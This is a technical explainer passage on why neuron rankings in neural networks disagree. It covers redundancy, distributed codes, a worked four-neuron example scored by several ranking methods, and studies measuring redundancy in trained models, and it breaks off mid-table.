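# Redundancy in neural networks and why neuron rankings disagree

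## Neurons, distributed codes and redundancy

To rank the neurons in a trained neural network, a researcher picks a concept, such as whether a noun is plural, or a behaviour, such as writing a word that starts with a vowel after "an". A ranking method then scores every neuron for it and sorts the neurons by score. Researchers use the top of the list to explain what the network computes or to change its behaviour by editing a few neurons. They also use the ranking to decide which neurons to leave out of a smaller copy.

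Many methods rank neurons by their relevance to a concept, but two methods applied to the same network and concept often return lists with few neurons in common. One reason is that the methods measure different things. For example, one measures how well a neuron's activity predicts that a noun is plural, while another measures how much the output changes when the neuron is removed. The other reason is redundancy. Many neurons carry the same information or perform the same function and can partly replace one another, so there may be no single correct list.

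### The parts of a network

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers, each computing a new list from the one before. The list at a given layer is called that layer's activation vector. A neuron is one position in that vector, and its activation is the number at that position for a particular input.

Current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector per token, the residual stream. Attention heads and multilayer perceptrons read from this vector and add to it. An attention head moves information between tokens: it gives each earlier token a weight and adds a weighted mixture of what it finds there. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on one token at a time. It computes a long list of hidden numbers, 14,336 per layer in the open model Llama-3.1-8B,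 and these hidden units are what researchers usually mean by a transformer's neurons. Each hidden unit has a fixed output vector v, and the MLP adds

h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + hₘvₘ

to the residual stream, where h is each unit's activation. The input settles how much of a neuron's vector goes in, and never which vector. For this reason Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, treat a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. In many recent models the activation can also be strongly negative, and the neuron then subtracts its vector.

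After the last layer, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the sum of all the results gives the probabilities that make up the next-token distribution. For example, after "Diagnostic services play an", Llama-3.1-8B gives "essential" a probability of 0.75. To find out what some neurons contribute, researchers ablate them and see how much the distribution changes. Ablating neurons means replacing their activations with zero, an average or values from another input. A common measure of the change is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

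### Local and distributed codes

The simplest way to store concepts in a network is to give each one its own neuron. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) called this a local representation in *Distributed Representations*. In a distributed representation, each concept is a pattern over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many concepts. Local codes are easy to read and build by hand, but they need many neurons when things have parts. Hinton's example in *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding* is a big yellow Volkswagen. A local code needs a neuron for exactly that combination, and it is unclear whether that neuron was set aside in advance or created on the spot.

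The 1986 chapter uses a dot on a plane to show the advantage of a distributed code. Suppose 100 on/off neurons encode the dot's position in a square. A local code divides the square into a 10-by-10 grid with one neuron per cell, so a dot that travels straight across produces 10 different codes. A distributed code instead assigns each neuron a large circle, with a radius of a fifth of the square's side, and places the circles at random so that they overlap. At most points the dot lies inside about a dozen circles. On its way across it passes through about 40 of them and, ignoring edge effects, crosses 80 boundaries. Each crossing switches a neuron on or off, so the dot produces about 80 codes instead of 10, although each neuron alone locates the dot much less precisely.

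Hinton and colleagues called this coarse coding. With n neurons whose zones have radius r in a k-dimensional space, accuracy is proportional to n·rᵏ⁻¹, while the accuracy of a local grid grows only with the kth root of n. In six dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies the accuracy by 32. But when many dots are present at once, each zone contains several and the pattern no longer determines where they are, so the method suits sparse features. Their rule of thumb was that zones should be about as wide as the gaps between dots.

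If a neuron is removed from the grid, the network cannot detect a dot in that neuron's cell. Removing one from the overlapping code only blurs the position slightly, because a dot in its zone still activates about a dozen others. When neurons are ranked for a single spot, one neuron clearly ranks first in the grid, while about a dozen are nearly tied in the overlapping code.

A distributed code need not be redundant. Three on/off neurons can represent eight objects in binary, from 000 to 111. Each object is a pattern over all three neurons, and losing any one neuron merges the eight objects into four indistinguishable pairs.

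### Three things that go by the name of redundancy

Bi, Zhu and Calhoun (2025), in *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization*, collected uses of "redundancy" from information theory, neuroscience, statistics and physics. They proposed a single definition to cover these uses, which measures how far the joint distribution of a set of variables lies from the distribution they would have if they were independent. This definition is precise, and it gives zero only under full independence. However, a single number leaves out distinctions that matter for neuron rankings.

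Some neurons are near copies of each other: their activations rise and fall together across inputs. Doimo and colleagues (2022), as summarised by Bi and colleagues, found that wide networks form groups of these near copies. Two ranking methods can then appear to disagree because they pick different members of the same group.

Information can also be readable from many different subsets of neurons even when no two neurons are alike. Take 100 neurons and a concept that is present half the time. Let each neuron's activation be 0.5 when the concept is present and −0.5 when it is absent, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Any two neurons correlate at only 0.2, and guessing from a single neuron whether the concept is present gives the right answer 69 per cent of the time. Guessing from the average of any 25 neurons is right 99.4 per cent of the time, because averaging shrinks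 the noise. The other 75 neurons are therefore dispensable for reading the concept. Vedant Nanda and colleagues (2023), according to Bi and colleagues' summary, reported a similar effect in pretrained networks and called it diffuse redundancy. They found that a random sample of a layer's neurons worked almost as well on later tasks as the whole layer.

Neurons can also be redundant because others can take over their function, which has to be shown by intervention. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found six neurons in six different layers of Llama-3.1-8B that promote vowel-initial words after "an". They isolated these neurons by silencing every other MLP neuron in those layers except four that matter on a large share of all prompts. With all six in place, the next-token distribution stayed close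 to the intact model's, with a mean KL divergence of 0.06. Removing any one of them left the divergence between 0.06 and 0.07, while removing all six raised it to 4.56. In this setting, a method that scores neurons by deleting them one at a time would score all six near zero, even though together they largely determine the next word. But in a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

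Any of these can hold without the others. Two neurons may have identical activations but different output vectors, so that one raises the logit of "essential" while the other lowers the logit of a comma, and neither can replace the other. If the later layers in the 100-neuron example connect to only one of the 100, deleting that neuron destroys the behaviour, but a probe (a small classifier trained to predict a concept from activations) can still predict the concept from the remaining 99. Replaceable function requires neither copies nor shared information. A backup neuron might stay near zero on all ordinary inputs and become active only when another neuron is missing, so recordings from the undamaged network would not reveal it.

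### Whether a neuron has one job

For years, the standard view was that a single neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition. A 768-dimensional space has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but it has room for many more that are nearly perpendicular. If a network has more concepts to track than neurons, and most concepts are absent from any given input, training can assign each concept one of these nearly perpendicular directions, with slight interference when two concepts occur together. Coarse coding relies on the same sparsity. Each neuron then responds to a mixture of concepts, and researchers call it polysemantic.

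Evidence supported this view. Anthropic (2022) reported that neurons in large language models seemed to match clean features only rarely. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and pointed to a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that fires for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, when GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, the explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of them, or 1.7 per cent. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in the older image network AlexNet, principal components, which are directions across many neurons, gave more complete and easily understood explanations than neurons did.

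In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued against a position he had helped to establish. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative activations of each neuron, counted separately) have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He thinks most of the apparently arbitrary mixing is generalisation that has branched out from an original job. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". He interprets the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of V shapes.

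The rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent comes partly from a different model and partly from a different test. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent of 500 sampled neurons in GPT-2 XL, the model behind the old figure. "Has one main meaning" is also an easier standard than "a short description accounts for most of the variance". Cammarata says the percentage depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single thing. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

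Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron they describe, in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adds the token "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Classifying this neuron by its inputs would therefore give two unrelated topics, even though its output is one name.

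Goodfire's companion paper is more cautious than the essay. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that most neurons in the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have a single or clearly dominant function, but they accept that some are polysemantic. They also silenced the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the model's expert layers (MLP blocks of which only a few run on each token), which raised its prediction loss by only 2.9 per cent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed per token to keep the rise in loss within that 2.9 per cent. Among the non-expert models, larger versions needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 to 286,000 in the largest.

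The newer work makes it hard to argue that most neurons are arbitrary mixtures, at least when they fire strongly. It is much less help in finding a short list of the neurons behind a concept, because every neuron in a network could have exactly one role while fifty of them shared the same role. Shone and Dunlap's results on facts look rather like this. Making a model get a fact wrong usually meant changing many neurons, each of which was readable and generally stood for a concept related to the fact.

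### Comparing two lists

To compare two rankings, researchers usually take the top k neurons from each and count how many appear in both lists. Dividing that count by the number of distinct neurons across both lists gives the Jaccard index, which ranges from 0 when the lists share no neurons to 1 when they contain the same neurons.

Some overlap arises by chance. Suppose two lists each contain 100 neurons chosen at random from a layer of 768, the width of the activation vector in small transformers such as BERT-base. Each neuron on one list has a 100/768 chance of appearing on the other, so the expected number in common is 100 × 100/768, or about 13, which corresponds to a Jaccard index of 0.07. The number in common falls between 7 and 19 about 95% of the time. For three random lists, the expected number common to all three is 100 × (100/768)², or about 1.7.

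A raw count of shared neurons means little without the size of the layer. If two lists of 100 neurons have ten in common, that is slightly fewer than expected by chance in a layer of 768 neurons, but 14 times the 0.7 expected by chance in a Llama-3.1-8B layer, which has 14,336 MLP neurons. The Jaccard index is 0.05 in both cases. The index also depends on the length of the lists. Two random lists that each contain half the layer have an index of about a third.

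Even when the chance level is known, low overlap is ambiguous if a network is redundant. Suppose two methods each select 25 neurons in the example of the 100 noisy neurons. Because all the neurons are equally good, small random variations in the sample determine which rank highest. The lists will share about six neurons, as random lists would, yet both predict the concept with 99.4 per cent accuracy. Overlap at chance level may mean that one of the methods found nothing, or that the layer held far more good neurons than either list could include.

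## How ranking methods score a neuron, worked on a four-neuron network

Take a network whose only task is to decide whether a noun is plural. The concept Y is 1 for a plural noun and 0 for a singular one, and the two are equally common. The network has four neurons:

- a = Y
- b = Y
- c = 3Y, with no outgoing weight, so it cannot affect the output
- d = 1 on every input

The output is 1 when a + b + 2d is at least 2.75, and 0 otherwise. That sum is 4 for a plural noun and 2 for a singular one, so the network is right every time. Neurons a and b are exact copies of each other. Neuron c varies more than either of them but has no effect on the output. Neuron d carries no information about the noun, but without its constant contribution the sum would never reach the threshold.

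### Comparing activations with labels

The cheapest method compares a neuron's average activation on plural nouns with its average on singular ones. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, call it Probeless, because it needs no trained classifier. A neuron's score is

Σ |q(z) − q(z′)|

where q(z) is its average activation on inputs with label z, and the sum runs over pairs of labels. With two labels this is simply the absolute difference between two averages. One pass over the data is enough to score every neuron. Here c comes first with 3, a and b follow with 1 each, and d gets 0.

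This order is correct about one thing: c's activation changes most between singular and plural nouns. It would be wrong to conclude that c is the best evidence for plurality, since a and b predict it just as perfectly, or that the network uses c. The score also depends on units. Multiply a by ten and divide its outgoing weight by ten, and the network's output stays the same on every input, yet a now scores 10 and comes first. Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, advise considering a common scale when variables are not comparable. The usual way is to standardise each neuron by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. After that a, b and c are the same variable, −1 for singular and +1 for plural, and they tie. (Neuron d has no spread to divide by, so it stays at 0.)

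Papers define "Probeless" differently. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) omits the absolute value and scores a neuron as its average with the concept minus its average without it. A neuron that drops from 5 to 0 on plural nouns would rank first under Antverg and Belinkov's formula and last under this one.

A second method first turns each activation into a yes or no by asking whether it exceeds a threshold. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, then compute the intersection over union, or IoU:

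(inputs where the neuron is active and the concept is present) / (inputs where at least one of these holds)

This is the Jaccard index again, applied to sets of inputs instead of lists of neurons. It also takes only one pass over the data. With the threshold at zero, a, b and c all score 1. Neuron d is active on every input and the concept is present in half of them, so d scores 0.5 even though its output is constant. If the threshold is each neuron's own average, d never exceeds it and scores 0.

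Mu and Andreas used both kinds of threshold. In a language model they counted any activation above zero. In an image model they gave each neuron its own threshold, which only 0.5 per cent of pixels exceeded. A threshold that strict limits the score. If a concept covers 10 per cent of the pixels, a neuron active on 0.5 per cent cannot score above 0.05, even if it is active only on the concept. A neuron with a low IoU can therefore still cover part of the concept very reliably. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) still uses IoU, matching neurons to combinations such as "(cat or dog) and brown".

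The union matters because simpler ratios are easy to satisfy. The share of plural nouns on which a neuron is active would give d a perfect score, because it ignores activity on other inputs. The share of a neuron's active inputs that show the concept ignores cases where the concept is present but the neuron is inactive. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, imagine a neuron that is active for dogs and cats. All its active pictures show animals, so "animal" scores as high as "pet" on that ratio. In their set of six pictures, IoU is 1 for "pet" and 0.5 for "animal".

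Oikarinen and colleagues also corrupted the labels to see which scores would change. They were judging descriptions of a given neuron rather than ranking neurons for a given concept, but the formulas are the same. IoU passed their checks, while the difference of class means failed. This can happen when a concept is rare. Suppose only 1 per cent of nouns were plural and someone erased half of the plural labels at random. The class-mean difference for c would fall only from 3 to 2.985, because the mislabelled plurals would make up about 0.5 per cent of the nouns labelled singular. Its IoU would fall from 1 to 0.5.

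Both methods also depend on which inputs the researcher uses for contrast. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, give the example of looking for a "politician" neuron. If the other inputs are random words, few of them concern people, so a neuron for people in general will look just as good. If all the inputs are people's names, a neuron for politics in general will look just as good. In the four-neuron data, if every plural noun in the sample ended in "s" and no singular noun did, c could be a detector for words ending in "s" and no score would show it.

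### Probe weights, and what a penalty does to copies

A probe looks at all the neurons together. The usual kind multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability that the noun is plural. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, trained such a probe by minimising

−Σ log P(correct label) + λ₁ Σ |wᵢ| + λ₂ Σ wᵢ²

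and then ranked the neurons by the absolute size of their weights. The first term penalises wrong predictions and the other two penalise large weights. With λ₂ = 0 the penalty is called L1, or the lasso. With λ₁ = 0 it is called L2, or ridge. A mixture of the two is an elastic net. The cost is one training run for a small classifier on recorded activations.

On standardised activations, a, b and c are identical, so the probe's predictions depend only on the total weight W that the three share. The L1 penalty is W for every split without negative weights, whether a gets all of it, each neuron gets a third, or b and c share it and a gets nothing. These splits are equally good, and the training software determines which one the probe learns. The L2 penalty is W² if one neuron gets all the weight but only 3 × (W/3)² = W²/3 for an equal split, which is the unique best solution.

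Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, proved for linear regression in general that any strictly convex penalty, meaning one whose curve has no straight stretches, gives identical variables identical weights. The L1 penalty has straight stretches and allows any division of the weight between identical variables. The elastic net is strictly convex whenever λ₂ is above zero, so it also gives them identical weights.

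For neurons that are merely similar, Zou and Hastie give a bound. When two weights have the same sign, their difference is at most

(Σ|y| / λ₂) × √(2(1 − ρ))

where y is the target and ρ is the correlation between the two variables. The square root is 0.14 for near copies with a correlation of 0.99, and 1.26 for neurons that correlate at only 0.2, like the hundred noisy ones described earlier. The bound also loosens as λ₂ shrinks, so a light penalty guarantees little unless the neurons are exact copies. Dalvi and colleagues did choose light penalties, 0.00001 for each term, because heavier ones hurt the probe. On English parts of speech, accuracy was 94.0 per cent without penalties, 93.4 per cent with the ones they chose and 82.7 per cent with both at 0.001.

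An L1 list with only a on it is correct in the sense that a alone is enough to predict Y. It doesn't show that b and c carry less information about plurals, because the choice of a over them was arbitrary. L2 can also mislead, because it splits weight among copies. If the network had a hundred copies of a, each would receive a hundredth of the weight, and a weaker neuron without copies could outrank all of them.

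Scale matters here too. Without standardisation, a weight of ⅓ on c has the same effect as a weight of 1 on a, so the L1 probe puts all its weight on c and the L2 probe gives c three times the weight of a or b. Neuron c would then rank first, again because its values are larger.

When a concept has more than two values, each neuron has one weight per value, so there is a further choice about how to rank the neurons. Dalvi and colleagues took the top neurons for each value in turn. Antverg and Belinkov pointed out that if one value has ten important neurons and another has two, each value gets five of the first ten places, so three places go to unimportant neurons. They instead ranked neurons by their average absolute weight. Both versions are "the linear probe ranking", but they can produce different lists from the same trained probe.

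Dalvi and colleagues also ranked neurons without labels. They hypothesized that important neurons appear in all the networks trained on the same task, so they trained several and scored each neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in another network. A copy of a neuron gets the same score as the original.

### Adding neurons one at a time

Another method builds the list by repeatedly adding the neuron that most improves prediction, instead of ranking neurons by their weights. Done naively, this takes a lot of computation. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) explains that, for BERT's 768-dimensional vectors, choosing the first neuron requires training 768 probes, choosing the second requires another 767, and so on. In *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) put the total for fifty neurons at about 38,400.

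Torroba Hennigen and colleagues avoided this by describing the activations for each value v of the concept with a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions:

p(h | v) = N(h; μᵥ, Σᵥ)

Here μᵥ holds the average activations and Σᵥ their variances and covariances. Bayes' rule turns these curves into a probability for each value given the activations. Keeping only the entries of μᵥ and Σᵥ for a smaller group of neurons gives the Gaussian for that group, so a single training run on all 768 neurons is enough for every subset. The method starts with an empty list and at each step adds the neuron that gives the correct labels the highest probability on held-out data.

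In the four-neuron network, a, b and c each determine Y completely, giving one bit of information, so any of them may rank first. (These figures use exact frequencies because the Gaussian formula fails when activations don't vary within a class.) Once one is chosen, the other two add nothing and tie for second place with d, which carries no information about Y. A low place on a greedy list means that a neuron adds little to those above it, though it may still carry all the information about the concept.

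Exact copies are an extreme case. If each copy had its own independent noise, like the hundred noisy neurons, a second copy would help, so Guyon and Elisseeff argue that such variables are not truly redundant.

### Removing one neuron

None of the scores so far involves the output. In place of Y, the simplest test of whether the network needs a neuron uses the network's performance M, here its accuracy:

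score of i = M(intact network) − M(network with neuron i replaced)

In the small network, it matters a great deal whether we replace a neuron's value with zero or with its average. Experiments are needed to determine how much this choice matters in real models. Scoring neurons this way takes one run over the test data per neuron, or about 459,000 runs for all the MLP neurons in the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

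Setting d to zero lowers the sum to 2 for plural nouns and 0 for singular ones, so the network always outputs "singular" and its accuracy falls to 50 per cent. Setting a to zero lowers the plural sum from 4 to 3, which is still above the threshold, so accuracy stays at 100 per cent. Setting b to zero has the same effect, and removing c changes nothing. Zero ablation therefore ranks d first and shows no loss of accuracy for the other three.

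If we replace each neuron in turn with its average, all four score zero, even d. Since d is always 1, replacing it with its average changes nothing. Replacing a with its average of 0.5 gives sums of 3.5 and 2.5, which are on the correct sides of the threshold.

Replacing both a and b with zeros makes the sum always 2, so the network always answers "singular". Replacing both with their averages makes the sum always 3, so the network always answers "plural". Accuracy falls by 50 points either way. The six neurons behind vowel-initial words in Llama-3.1-8B followed the same pattern.

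Zero ablation correctly shows that the network fails without d, so d is necessary in the usual sense that removing it changes the behaviour. But d does not represent plurality, and the network could do without it if the threshold were changed to 0.75. Mean ablation correctly shows that the network does not depend on the variation of any single neuron. The layer as a whole still matters, even though all four neurons score zero under mean ablation.

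### Estimating a removal from a gradient

Hundreds of thousands of runs are often too many, so researchers estimate the effect of a removal from a gradient. The gradient of an output F with respect to a neuron's activation h is the rate at which F changes as h changes. If that rate held all the way down to zero, removing the neuron would lower F by

h × ∂F/∂h

*Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (Onami, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses this score with F as the probability of the correct answer, averaged over a set of training questions. One backward pass per example, as in training, gives the score for every neuron.

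The output of the four-neuron network jumps from 0 to 1, so its gradient is zero wherever it exists. The natural alternative is to use the gradient of the sum before the threshold, a + b + 2d, which is 1 for a, 1 for b, 0 for c and 2 for d. Multiplying each gradient by the neuron's activation, taking the absolute value and averaging over singular and plural nouns gives scores of 2 for d, 0.5 each for a and b, and 0 for c.

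The estimate is exact for this sum. Zeroing a lowers the sum by 0.5 on average, and zeroing d lowers it by 2. The gradient method gives a a positive score and zero ablation gives it 0, but these results are consistent because the gradient score measures the change in the sum, while the ablation score measures whether the final answer flips. d's score is four times a's because the method measures activations from zero, not because d contributes four times as much to telling plurals from singulars. If we measure from each neuron's average instead, using |h − average| × |gradient|, a and b still score 0.5 and d scores 0.

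The estimate gets worse when the output is curved. If we replace the hard threshold with a steep, smooth one, the probability of "plural" becomes 1 / (1 + exp(−10(s − 2.75))), where s is the sum. For a plural noun the probability is almost exactly 1, where the curve is almost flat, so every neuron scores below 0.0001. Yet zeroing a would lower the probability by 0.076, and zeroing d would lower it by nearly 1. A gradient score can therefore be small because the output is saturated, however much the output relies on the neuron.

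Integrated gradients deal with this by following the gradient along a path. They move all activations in a straight line from a reference point h′ to their actual values h, and average the gradient on the way:

score of i = (hᵢ − hᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂hᵢ (h′ + t(h − h′)) dt

The path for a plural noun starts from all zeros and crosses the steep part of the curve. The scores are 0.25 each for a and b, 0.5 for d and 0 for c, which add up to 1, the total rise in the probability. In practice one approximates the integral in steps, and each step needs its own backward pass, so twenty steps take about twenty times as much computation as the simple product. Onami and colleagues wanted to score every neuron in models with billions of parameters, so they chose the simple product.

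### Sharing credit among neurons that replace one another

Single ablation gives a and b nothing because each covers for the other. Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains of a coalition among its members, solve this by testing each neuron in every possible company. Let v(S) be the accuracy when only the neurons in a group S work normally and the others stay at a baseline value. With n neurons, the Shapley value of neuron i is

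Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all groups S that do not contain i. An easier way to think of it is to start with every neuron at its baseline, restore them in random order and credit each one with the accuracy it adds at its turn. The Shapley value is the average credit over all orders.

With a baseline of zero, accuracy starts at 50 per cent and rises to 100 per cent once d and at least one of a and b are working. Neurons a, b and d can be restored in six orders. In the four orders that don't begin with d, accuracy rises when d is restored, so d gets the credit. In the other two, the second neuron restored gets the credit, which is a in one order and b in the other. The rise is ½, so d gets 4/6 × ½ = 1/3, and a and b get 1/6 × ½ = 1/12 each. Neuron c gets 0.

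If the baseline is each neuron's average, d already has its normal value, so restoring it never changes accuracy and its score is 0. Restoring either a or b, whichever comes first, raises accuracy to 100 per cent, so each scores 1/4.

In both cases the values add up to ½, the whole gap between the baseline and the intact network, and copies get equal shares. The values divide the credit fairly, given a baseline, but they don't predict the effect of removing a single neuron. For example, a and b have positive values, but removing either one alone doesn't lower accuracy. Redundancy also shrinks each neuron's value. If fifty neurons could each do the job alone, each would get a fiftieth of the credit, or 1 point of accuracy out of 50. A neuron with a separate, minor role worth 2 points would then rank above all fifty.

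The formula uses every possible group of neurons. Four neurons form 16 groups, but the 14,336 neurons in a Llama layer form 2^14,336. For large networks, researchers estimate the score by restoring neurons in randomly sampled orders, which still takes one run for each neuron restored.

### The scores side by side

| Method | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of class means | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
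| IoU, active above zero | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| L1 probe weight, standardised | any share of W | any share of W | any share of W | 0 |
| L2 or elastic-net probe weight, standardised | W/3 | W/3 | W/3 | 0 |
| Greedy selection, bits if added first | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Greedy selection, bits if added after a copy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero ablation, points of accuracy lost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Mean ablation, points of accuracy lost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
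| Absolute activation × gradient of the sum | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Shapley value of accuracy, zero baseline | 1/12 | 1/12 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Shapley value of accuracy, mean baseline | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

Every number in this table is correct, and none of the disagreement comes from noise. Neuron c scores well on methods that use only labels and scores zero on methods that involve the output. Neuron d ranks first in three rows, all of which use zero as the reference point.

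An engineer who wants to shrink this network as far as possible can drop c, drop either a or b but not both, and replace d with a lower threshold. This leaves one neuron, and the network still makes no mistakes. No ranking of the four neurons can show that only one of a and b can be dropped, because whether one can be dropped depends on whether the other is kept, and a ranking only gives each neuron a single position.

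### Why no list is best at every length

To be the best for a single purpose, such as predicting the concept from as few neurons as possible, a ranking would need its first k neurons to be the best group of that size for every k.

Finding the best group of neurons is hard. A layer of 768 neurons has 294,528 pairs, about 75 million triples and roughly 10⁷⁹ groups of fifty. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of neurons. Shortcuts based on individual scores can miss good groups. In an example from Guyon and Elisseeff, the class is 1 when exactly one of two variables is on. Each variable is on equally often in both classes, so its class means are equal and it is useless alone, but the two together determine the class.

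That example needs a probe that can combine neurons non-linearly, but the problem also occurs with simple sums. One neuron could be Y plus a large random number, and another could be that same random number. On its own, the first barely predicts Y and the second doesn't predict it at all, but subtracting the second from the first gives Y exactly. Hamilton (1987), in a paper subtitled *Correlated Variables Are Not Always Redundant*, describes an extreme case in regression, where two variables that barely correlate with the target predict it perfectly together.

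More computing power would help with the search but would not produce the ideal ranking, because that ranking may not exist. Cover (1974), in *The Best Two Independent Measurements Are Not the Two Best*, showed that the best single measurement can be missing from the best pair. The same pattern appears in the following example. Type u neurons match Y on 80 per cent of inputs, for both singular and plural nouns. Type v neurons are never active for singular nouns and are active for half of the plural ones. Given the noun, all the neurons vary independently.

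| Neurons used | Accuracy of the best guess |
|---|---|
| one u | 80% |
| one v | 75% |
| two u | 80% |
| one u and one v | 85% |
| two v | 87.5% |

Adding a second u to the first does not help, because when the two disagree one can only guess at random. A second v is useful because an active v is proof of a plural, and two v's detect three quarters of the plurals instead of half. So the best single neuron is a u, but the best pair is two v's. Since the top two neurons in a ranking always include the top one, no ranking can have both the best single neuron in first place and the best pair in the first two places.

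*On the Possible Orderings in the Measurement Selection Problem* (Cover and Van Campenhout, 1977) shows that any ranking of groups of measurements by error can occur in some problem, provided that adding a measurement never makes a group worse. This holds even when the measurements follow a joint Gaussian distribution. The greedy Gaussian method's choices are therefore not guaranteed to be the best, even when its assumption about the shape of the data is true.

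Gurnee and colleagues partly overcame this difficulty. For small k, they used an algorithm that finds a provably optimal group of k neurons. They ran it separately for each k, so a larger group did not have to contain the smaller ones. To keep the computation manageable, they first kept only the neurons with the largest differences between class means. Each group is therefore provably optimal only among those neurons, and the first step could discard a pair like Guyon and Elisseeff's, which has no difference between class means.

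## How much redundancy trained networks contain

In the four-neuron network, a and b are copies by design, but researchers have to measure the redundancy in a trained network. Most of them use roughly the same method, which is to record the activations, discard some of the neurons and check how well the rest predict something.

### Grouping neurons that correlate

Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues studied two early language models, BERT and XLNet, in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (2020). Each model has an embedding layer and 12 further layers. Each of the 768 positions in a layer's output counts as a neuron, so each model has 9,984 neurons.

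They ran about 44,000 tokens of text through each model and computed the correlation ρ between every two neurons. They defined the distance between two neurons as 1 − |ρ|, so neurons that always move in opposite directions count as close. Their clustering method starts with each neuron in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters with the smallest average distance between their neurons. It stops when that distance exceeds a chosen threshold. They then kept one random neuron from each cluster and trained new classifiers on those neurons for eleven tasks, ranging from parts of speech to sentiment.

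With a threshold of 0.7, 85 per cent of BERT's neurons and 92 per cent of XLNet's could be dropped without lowering the average accuracy, leaving about 1,500 neurons in BERT and 800 in XLNet.

This threshold is loose, because a distance of 0.7 corresponds to a correlation of 0.3, at which one neuron accounts for only 9 per cent of the other's variance. Many neurons that shared a cluster were therefore far from being copies. Yet clustering at this threshold would miss the redundancy in the hundred noisy neurons described earlier. Any 75 of them are dispensable, but they correlate at 0.2, so they are 0.8 apart and would never merge.

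The 85 per cent figure also applies to all the layers together. At a stricter threshold of 0.3, about 95 per cent of clusters contained only neurons from the same layer or adjacent ones. Some of this pattern probably results from the architecture. Each layer adds to a running vector, so a given position often holds a similar number one layer later.

In a separate test, Dalvi and colleagues ranked the neurons by elastic-net probe weights and looked for the shortest list that kept 97 per cent of the full accuracy. In BERT they needed 290 neurons for parts of speech, 750 for dividing sentences into phrases and only 10 for recognising that two questions mean the same thing. From these results they claimed that at least 92 per cent of neurons are redundant for any one task. But they counted irrelevant neurons as redundant too. If ten neurons are enough, the other 9,974 may repeat the same information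 or contain none of it, and this test cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

### Random subsets of a layer

Picking neurons at random does distinguish them. If most random samples work, the information must be spread widely through the layer. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, tried this on 30 pretrained image models. They took the last layer before the output, kept a random subset of its neurons and trained a linear probe to classify a new set of images. Their measure of redundancy is

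1 − f/n

where n is the number of neurons in the layer and f is the smallest number of random neurons that reaches a chosen share of the full layer's accuracy, averaged over five random picks. The table gives the percentage of neurons that they could discard while keeping 90 per cent of that accuracy.

| Model | Neurons in the layer | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Pets (37 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Flowers (102 classes) |
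|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 70 | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| ViT S-32 | 384 | 70 | 70 | 50 | 50 |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 80 | 90 | 50 | 50 |
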